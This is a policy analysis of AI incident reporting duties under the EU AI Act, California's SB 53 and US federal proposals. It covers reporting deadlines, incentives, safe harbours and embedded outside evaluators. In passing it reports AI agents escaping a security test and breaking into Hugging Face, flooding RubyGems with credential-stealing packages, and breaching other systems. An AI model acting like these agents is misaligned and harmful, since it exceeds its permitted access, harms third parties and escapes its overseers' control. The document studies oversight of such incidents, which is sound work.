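The tool that rejected the returning bookkeeper would be high-risk under the AI Act because it assesses job applicants. The recruitment agency that built it would be its provider, so Article 72 would require the agency to keep monitoring the tool and collecting data on its performance. If the ratings broke EU discrimination law, the agency would have to report this under Article 73.

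The agency would have to report the incident as soon as it established that the tool had probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. According to *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide, the first report may be incomplete, and the provider must investigate without spoiling the evidence. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, notes that a report also triggers follow-up steps, including an investigation and corrective measures.

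The agency has no such duty yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies had not written the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had been published by October 2026.

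The duty to report may already apply to AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to these products since 2 August 2026. Both articles are in a different chapter of the Act from the design rules for high-risk systems, so the amendments may have delayed only the design rules. If so, a lift manufacturer already has to report serious incidents involving an AI safety component, two years before it has to follow the design rules for that component.

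### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to track and document serious incidents and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments did not postpone it.

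"Without undue delay" is hard to enforce because it doesn't specify a number of days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that its model contributed to a serious injury, and resolves the problem on 30 April. Its first report to the AI Office is due by 16 March, and updates follow every four weeks. The final report isn't due until 29 June, which is 60 days after the problem was resolved and almost four months after the company learned of its model's role.

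Signatories also agree to look for incidents outside their own logs, in news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. Otherwise, a company could avoid filing reports by ignoring public accounts of incidents.

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to the accounting firm RSM. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked*, so model providers cannot rely on it.

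Article 55 may not require companies to report incidents that involve only unreleased models. Herbosch and Bastians explain that the Act clearly applies to models on the EU market, but less certainly to a model that a company is still developing or uses only in-house. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, after the agents had reached the internet but before they broke into Hugging Face. Herbosch and Bastians think that Sol's involvement more naturally triggers the duty to report, and that a report about Sol then has to cover the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident.

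OpenAI's record suggests that companies do not apply the duty consistently. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, but it did report its agents' takeover of the German wiki, which fits the Act's list of harms no better. It has not said whether it reported its agents' June breach of an Australian government health portal.

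The AI Office can investigate after a report, as it did with OpenAI. Article 78 of the Act requires regulators to keep information confidential but allows them to share it with their American counterparts. American officials might therefore learn of an incident in California from European regulators.

### California's first year

SB 53 requires much less in a report than the Code does. According to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

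Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The emergency services office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Californians cannot obtain the reports through public records requests and will see only the anonymised yearly summary.

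The office can do little else with a report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The institute's recommended amendments to SB 53 add that the office cannot order a technical investigation or share a report with other developers exposed to the same failure. If one company reported that its agents had escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, the governor could hear about it, but the office could not legally share the report with a rival running the same software.

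Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, also have to send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house, normally every three months. The summaries could reveal problems that never become reportable incidents. But the law requires only a summary of the assessments the company chose to carry out, so a company that assesses less has less to disclose.

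The state also does not check whether companies report everything they should. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits will test whether a company follows its published safety framework, but they may not find an incident that staff overlooked.

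There is little public evidence of how SB 53 has worked so far. The office's first yearly summary is not due until January 2027, and the best-known case is the Hugging Face breach, which officials decided OpenAI did not have to report. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing the law, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that the state will have to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Getting enough information is probably the more urgent problem for now, because the office will have little to triage unless the legislature widens the narrow reporting threshold, and each report contains only four items.

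California has started to move in that direction. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The order called for a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the Hugging Face breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the vetoed bill and SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

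The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing throughout development and use, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53 has not changed, and changing it would take a new law.

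A new definition would not be enough, because SB 53 covers only incidents involving models above its threshold for training computation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that public data do not show whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will be able to do the same damage. The institute therefore recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including unreleased ones. It also recommends that the office be able to add new kinds of reportable incident without waiting for the legislature.

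New York's law may protect reports from public disclosure less than California's does. KPMG's comparison lists exemptions from public records law in California and Illinois but none in New York's act, although New York's general rules on trade secrets may still apply.

### The federal government's demand

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer from September 2026, describes laws that could apply in particular cases. A listed company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it matters to investors. Every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its systems are. The false homicide tip probably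 would not have triggered a report under any of these laws, since it exposed no customer data and was unlikely to matter to investors.

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip and the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose such incidents "immediately" and to repair any damage quickly. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later. It assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, which include channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

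Hoefer cites no statute for the demand, and Merken and Scarcella had found no general duty to report just over three weeks earlier. The demand is probably best understood as a request with political weight. The word "immediately" also leaves unclear whether a company may first take a day or a week to find out what happened.

Political pressure can still be effective. In March 2026 the Department of War, where Michael works, removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of Claude. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a federal appeals court upheld the decision, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The dispute had nothing to do with incident reports, but companies that sell to the government may be reluctant to ignore the task force because of it, though developers with no government contracts have less to fear.

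Congress could supply the missing legal basis by passing the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, so a company might have to report what a model can do before any incident has occurred. The bill's value would depend heavily on which models the Commerce Department decides to cover and where it sets the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

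A separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state rules on incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with federal ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that under the draft, the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the new federal duties, leaving developers with no reporting duty. The article suggests making the ban depend on the federal duties remaining in force, which one sentence in the bill could do.

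California law already lets the state's emergency services office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Developers can then choose to follow the federal standard, but a developer that makes this choice and then fails to comply violates California law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on developers that choose it.

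### When the clock starts

California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, as would the one in Moran's bill. The 15-day limit in Article 73 runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. These deadlines therefore cannot shorten the weeks or months that may pass before anyone notices an incident.

It can also be unclear when a company has discovered something. If the law had required OpenAI to report that its agents were breaking out of their tests, the date of discovery could have been 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff misjudged, or 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

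| Deadline | Due date if discovery was 27 June | Due date if discovery was 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| 7 days | 4 July | 27 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. With the earlier starting date, a report under either of the two shorter deadlines would have reached the authorities before the break-in, and a report under the longest deadline would have arrived a day after it began. With the later starting date, all three reports would have come too late to prevent anything. The choice of starting date moves each deadline by 23 days, while the longest and shortest deadlines differ by 12. The starting date may therefore matter more than whether legislators set the deadline at 72 hours or 15 days.

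Most alerts are false, so if the reporting period began at the first alert, companies would have to report many false alarms or risk a fine. A rule could instead start the period when an employee confirms that an agent has breached its limits, even if nobody yet knows how far it got. Under that rule, OpenAI's reporting period would have begun in late May or early July, before the break-in.

When the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, companies also have an incentive not to look for incidents. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends pairing a wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

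### What a report contains

Reports can help other companies and regulators only if they contain enough detail. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the standard components that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed for mandatory reports. The table compares these components with what SB 53 and the Code of Practice require.

| Information | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | CSET's proposal |
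|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date | Timeline | Not a separate component |
| Type of incident | Reasons it qualifies | Chain of events | Yes |
| Harm, and who suffered it | Only if the description mentions it | Yes | Yes, including severity |
| The model's role | Whether it was in internal use | How the model was involved | Technical data |
| Root cause | No | Yes | Not a separate component |
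| Corrective action | No | Yes | Not a separate component |
| Surrounding circumstances | No | Partly, through the chain of events | Yes |

If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could have met its duty by giving the date and category of the incident, stating that agents in a security test had entered another company's servers, and confirming that the models were in internal use. The report could have omitted that staff had seen earlier warnings, how the agents got out, and whether OpenAI had closed the route. Under the Code, the chain of events and the root cause analysis should reveal most of this information, provided the company investigates honestly.

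The OECD has a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, intended as a benchmark across countries and sectors. It is more useful for comparing incidents than for early warning, because a company is unlikely to have information on all 29 criteria in the first few days. The Code avoids that problem by spreading the information over several reports. California could do the same by keeping its four questions for the first report and requiring a fuller one a month or two later.

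Asking the same questions would also save work. A developer that operates in California, New York and the EU may have to describe the same event to three authorities by three deadlines. If each authority asks for different information, staff will spend time in the first days of an emergency filling in separate forms, and the authorities will have trouble telling whether they have counted one incident three times.

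### How often the duties leave a trace

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure whether the safeguards that regulators expect are visible when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight after release, excluding malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs of compliance with nine provisions drawn from the AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and NIST's voluntary risk management framework. For example, they counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

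They found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 in 77.1% of incidents. Of the incidents where Article 73 was relevant, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report. Companies recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after outside pressure. Internal monitoring uncovered only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases exposed the rest.

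Mumtaz and colleagues call the missing cases "non-compliant", but few if any can have been breaches of Articles 72 and 73, which do not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027. The figures are better read as a rough baseline of what companies did before these duties applied. They are rough because the software searched public accounts, and a news story about a harm might not mention that the company had reported it to a regulator in confidence.

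The study also found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment in 99.6% of incidents, but this headline figure is weaker because the GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments. The figure also corresponds to 478 of all 480 incidents, although the GDPR applied to only 219 of them.

Of the incidents that internal monitoring detected, 87.5% met the Article 72 test at least partly, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that the internally detected group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. The method is also circular, because the software used how an incident came to light as one of its signs of monitoring, so an incident found by internal monitoring was always likely to pass.

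The study shows that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company was monitoring its system or told the authorities when the system failed. To find out how often companies meet their reporting duties, someone would have to compare the reports authorities receive with the incidents recorded in the press and public databases. Only the authorities hold those reports, and California will publish anonymised totals, so its emergency services office would have to make the comparison itself.

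## What makes companies report candidly

A regulator can check a company's reports against press coverage only for incidents that somebody outside the company noticed. For the rest, it depends on the company to report them. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a national reporting hub, describes the choice facing a laboratory that finds a dangerous flaw in its model. The laboratory can disclose the flaw publicly, notify the government in confidence, or quietly fix it before release.

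A company often does best by fixing a problem quietly. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, may be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Reporting may also drive customers away and show rivals how the company works, while most of the benefit goes to others. For example, OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which helped Anthropic and the organisations its model had entered, but not OpenAI.

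Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) compares AI with social media. Social media platforms had no duty to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers knew little about the risks until crises forced them to react.

### What silence costs

Suppose an incident will cost a company $10 million (*C*) if it becomes known, mostly in lawsuits and lost business. Reporting the incident makes that cost certain. A company that stays silent pays *C* only if somebody finds out, which has probability *p*, but it then also pays a penalty *F* for concealment. Silence therefore costs *p* × (*C* + *F*) on average, and reporting is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *F*).

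| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence, $1 million penalty | $10 million penalty | $100 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.55 million | $1 million | $5.5 million |
| 20% | $2.2 million | $4 million | $22 million |
| 50% | $5.5 million | $10 million | $55 million |
| 90% | $9.9 million | $18 million | $99 million |

The smallest penalty in the table is California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. With that penalty, staying silent is slightly cheaper than reporting even when the chance of discovery is 90%. A $10 million penalty lowers the break-even chance of discovery to 50%, and a $100 million penalty lowers it to 9%. For incidents with a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $190 million to make reporting cheaper.

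The figures are invented, and they leave out some good reasons to report. Reporting early can stop a small failure from becoming a large one, and customers and regulators may be more lenient with a company that does it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed minor cases that nobody outside the company had traced to it, so companies don't always decide by this calculation alone.

A company's incentives are worse when it can choose whether to look for incidents. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million if it became public, and outsiders have a 20% chance of exposing it. If the company spends $1 million on a search, finds the incident and reports it, it loses $11 million. If it doesn't search, it loses $2 million on average and faces no penalty for concealment, because it didn't know about the incident. A higher penalty for late reports changes neither figure, since it only raises the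 cost of searching and then staying silent.

### Confidentiality and the aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines.

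The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports of unsafe events and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* describes how NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and sends the reporter proof of filing.

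If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend their licence. The promise doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, and in recent years roughly 100,000 a year. These totals are good evidence that people will report when it is safe to do so, but it is hard to judge from them how safe flying is, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

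Confidentiality would protect AI developers less well than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. Anyone in the industry who read that agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into a site that hosts AI models could have guessed which company filed the report.

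Secrecy also keeps the people harmed from learning what went wrong. If a developer reported in confidence that its model marked down applicants with career breaks, the regulator could get the fault fixed, but the bookkeeper would still not know why she had lost the interview. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to notify the people affected while keeping its internal analysis secret, although that would bring back much of the legal and reputational risk.

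### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that a candid report will not be used, or not fully used, against the company that made it. GovAI recommends pilot schemes to encourage early reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit before they join and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

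In the example above, suppose a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting from $10 million to $2 million. With a penalty of only $1 million, reporting would then be cheaper than silence once the chance of discovery passed 18%, compared with 91% without the safe harbour. Raising the penalty to $10 million without a safe harbour would lower that threshold only to 50%. Making reports cheaper can therefore encourage reporting more than a large increase in fines, especially for incidents that outsiders are unlikely to find.

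But part of the $8 million the company saves may be compensation its victims would otherwise have received. If Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's report in court, it would have to prove OpenAI's mistakes by other means, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A broad safe harbour might also let a careless company avoid punishment just by filing a report.

A narrower safe harbour would keep the report itself out of court but let victims and regulators prove the same facts from logs and testimony. It could exclude reckless conduct, and reports filed only after the company learned that a journalist had the story. This is fairer to victims but protects the company less, so fewer companies would report. A safe harbour in one jurisdiction may not help much. If California promised not to use a report, its promise would not bind regulators in Europe, and a cautious lawyer might still advise the company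 to say as little as possible.

### Penalties and compulsory crash reports

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a study from Georgetown's CSET, Dixon and Frase (2024) report that between 2016 and 2021 NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance. From July 2021 to May 2023, it recorded 522 crashes involving various levels of automation. Dixon and Frase think the reporting order probably contributed to the increase.

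They are very likely right, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. An agency investigates far fewer crashes than it hears about, and more cars with these systems were on the road in the later period.

Companies that monitor their cars well can also look worse under a reporting duty. In the first data NHTSA published under the order, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers relied more on customers to report crashes. A manufacturer's rank by reported crashes therefore depended partly on how many of its crashes it learned about. The same would happen if a regulator ranked AI developers by reported control incidents.

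Companies can file misleading reports even when reporting is compulsory. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report.

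By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which hurt the company far more than $2 million in fines. AI developers don't need a comparable permit to train or release a model in California, so the state has less to threaten them with.

Whether a fine encourages reporting depends on its design as well as its size. A single fixed fine gives a company little reason to report an incident once it has missed the deadline. A fine that grows each week, with a large discount for companies that report before anyone else exposes the incident, would preserve some incentive. But heavy fines can also lead companies to report every trivial alert to be safe.

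### Medical devices and the duty to look

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, but warns that many events go unreported and that the reports alone cannot show how often a device fails.

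The best-known estimate of under-reporting dates from 1986, when the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that serious problems were less likely to be reported than minor ones. Manufacturers had to report problems at the time, but hospitals did not. Congress required hospitals to report in 1990, so the estimate doesn't describe the present system, but it illustrates how a reporting duty fails when the company that bears it depends on others for information. An AI developer is in a similar position when a recruitment agency sees bad ratings from its model and tells nobody.

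A duty to monitor would deal with part of this problem, and the Institute for Law & AI has recommended one for frontier developers. Regulators could enforce it with smaller fines if they checked for monitoring directly instead of waiting for outsiders to expose an incident. In the earlier example, a company that did not search saved $9 million on average. If authorities could discover the lack of monitoring only when outsiders exposed the incident, the penalty would have to exceed $45 million to remove that advantage. If a yearly audit had an 80% chance of detecting the lack of monitoring, a penalty of just over $11 million would be enough.

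A company can install monitors but set them so that they almost never raise an alert. An auditor who checks only whether the monitors exist would miss this, so the audit would need to include staged breaches or a sample of the company's logs.

### CSET's hybrid proposal

Dixon and Frase argue that neither compulsory nor voluntary reporting is enough alone. Part of their evidence comes from New York hospitals, where a compulsory state system recorded 11,028 harmful events between 1998 and 2003. A voluntary national system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The two systems defined reportable events differently, so unwillingness to report does not explain the whole gap.

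They also credit the compulsory data with making care safer. New York used the data to write rules in 2001 against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop of that size could easily be chance, so the number of reports is stronger evidence for compulsory reporting than this result.

Dixon and Frase propose combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report defined incidents and could volunteer reports of others, and members of the public could report harm through a separate channel. Under such a system, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face breach and could have volunteered its earlier warnings, and the bookkeeper could have complained about her rejection. The federal government would set minimum requirements for all reports, and individual agencies would adapt them to fields such as medicine or transport.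 An independent agency would investigate the most serious incidents.

If voluntary reports receive confidentiality and a safe harbour while compulsory reports carry fines, companies will try to classify their incidents as ones they don't have to report. To avoid this, the protections could depend on a report's quality and speed instead of on whether it was compulsory.

Dixon and Frase also suggest exploring automated data collection, similar to the flight recorders used to investigate plane crashes. A recorder preserves evidence whether or not the company wants to disclose it. For AI, this kind of logging would conflict with privacy.

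### Protection for staff who speak up

Employees can raise the chance that an unreported incident is discovered. Suppose outsiders have a 20% chance of exposing the incident and an employee has an independent 40% chance of disclosing it. The combined chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. If reporting would cost the company $10 million, and exposure after silence would cost that amount plus a $10 million penalty, silence would cost $10.4 million on average, slightly more than reporting.

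SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an AI agent operating somewhere it shouldn't would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected illegality but may not help if the conduct was dangerous but legal.

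The law also limits who can receive a protected disclosure. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to outside evaluators.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that omission could matter. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

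The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings. A company can have a legitimate reason to control confidential information, but firing people for breaking its rules can still make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company and its employees, if employees could also report a concern to someone the company does not control.

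### Assessors inside the company

If outside assessors can look for problems themselves, less depends on the company's willingness to report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also show little about whether a company's monitors cover all its systems or how its staff respond to alerts.

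In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Both companies have since announced arrangements on quite different terms.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
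|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

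Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Dmytro Syzov reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. He adds that Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture from METR's reports. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

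METR's November publications show how much redaction can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

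Redaction did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The company had little incentive to raise that possibility itself.

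Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would treat such ties as a conflict of interest. A month after the essay came out, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports, which answers part of the criticism. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

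There is also no established system for paying independent evaluators, and no standard for what they should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

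### The limits at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for each. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz likens to contract work. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

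*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because such a model caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal-only model, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press the company to act, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

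Assessors also have trouble talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This might well deter an employee who has a complaint about management.

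Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI influence over the evidence that is hardest to find in documents, such as whether a team ignored a warning. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

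*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when agents have already entered somebody's server, because the owner needs to know before the repair is finished.

The assessors did secure the right to describe these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's statement, and Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. Regulators with the power to demand records can use a refusal to decide which ones to ask for, though a refusal does not prove that the company is hiding an incident.

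## What governments would need to monitor AI systems directly

When OpenAI refuses an assessor's request, the assessor can only publish the refusal. A government could demand the records, but it would need the legal power to do so, somewhere safe to keep them and staff who could interpret them. How much of this a government needs depends on how it monitors. It can receive reports from companies and the public, gather publicly available evidence, test released models, or query the data that companies hold.

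| | Receiving reports | Gathering public evidence | Testing released models | Querying company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A reporting law, or an invitation to volunteer reports | Little beyond ordinary privacy and copyright rules | None for public versions; an agreement or law for special access | Contracts or a law that oblige companies to answer |
| Data | What the reporter discloses | Software registries, websites, news, surveys | The model's answers and actions | Usage figures, safety flags, agents' action logs |
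| Tools | A secure form and a case database | Programs that collect and sort public records | Test sets, computing power, isolated machines | A common record format and query software |
| Staff | Case officers and a few engineers | A few data analysts | Security and weapons specialists, test engineers | Engineers, statisticians, privacy lawyers |
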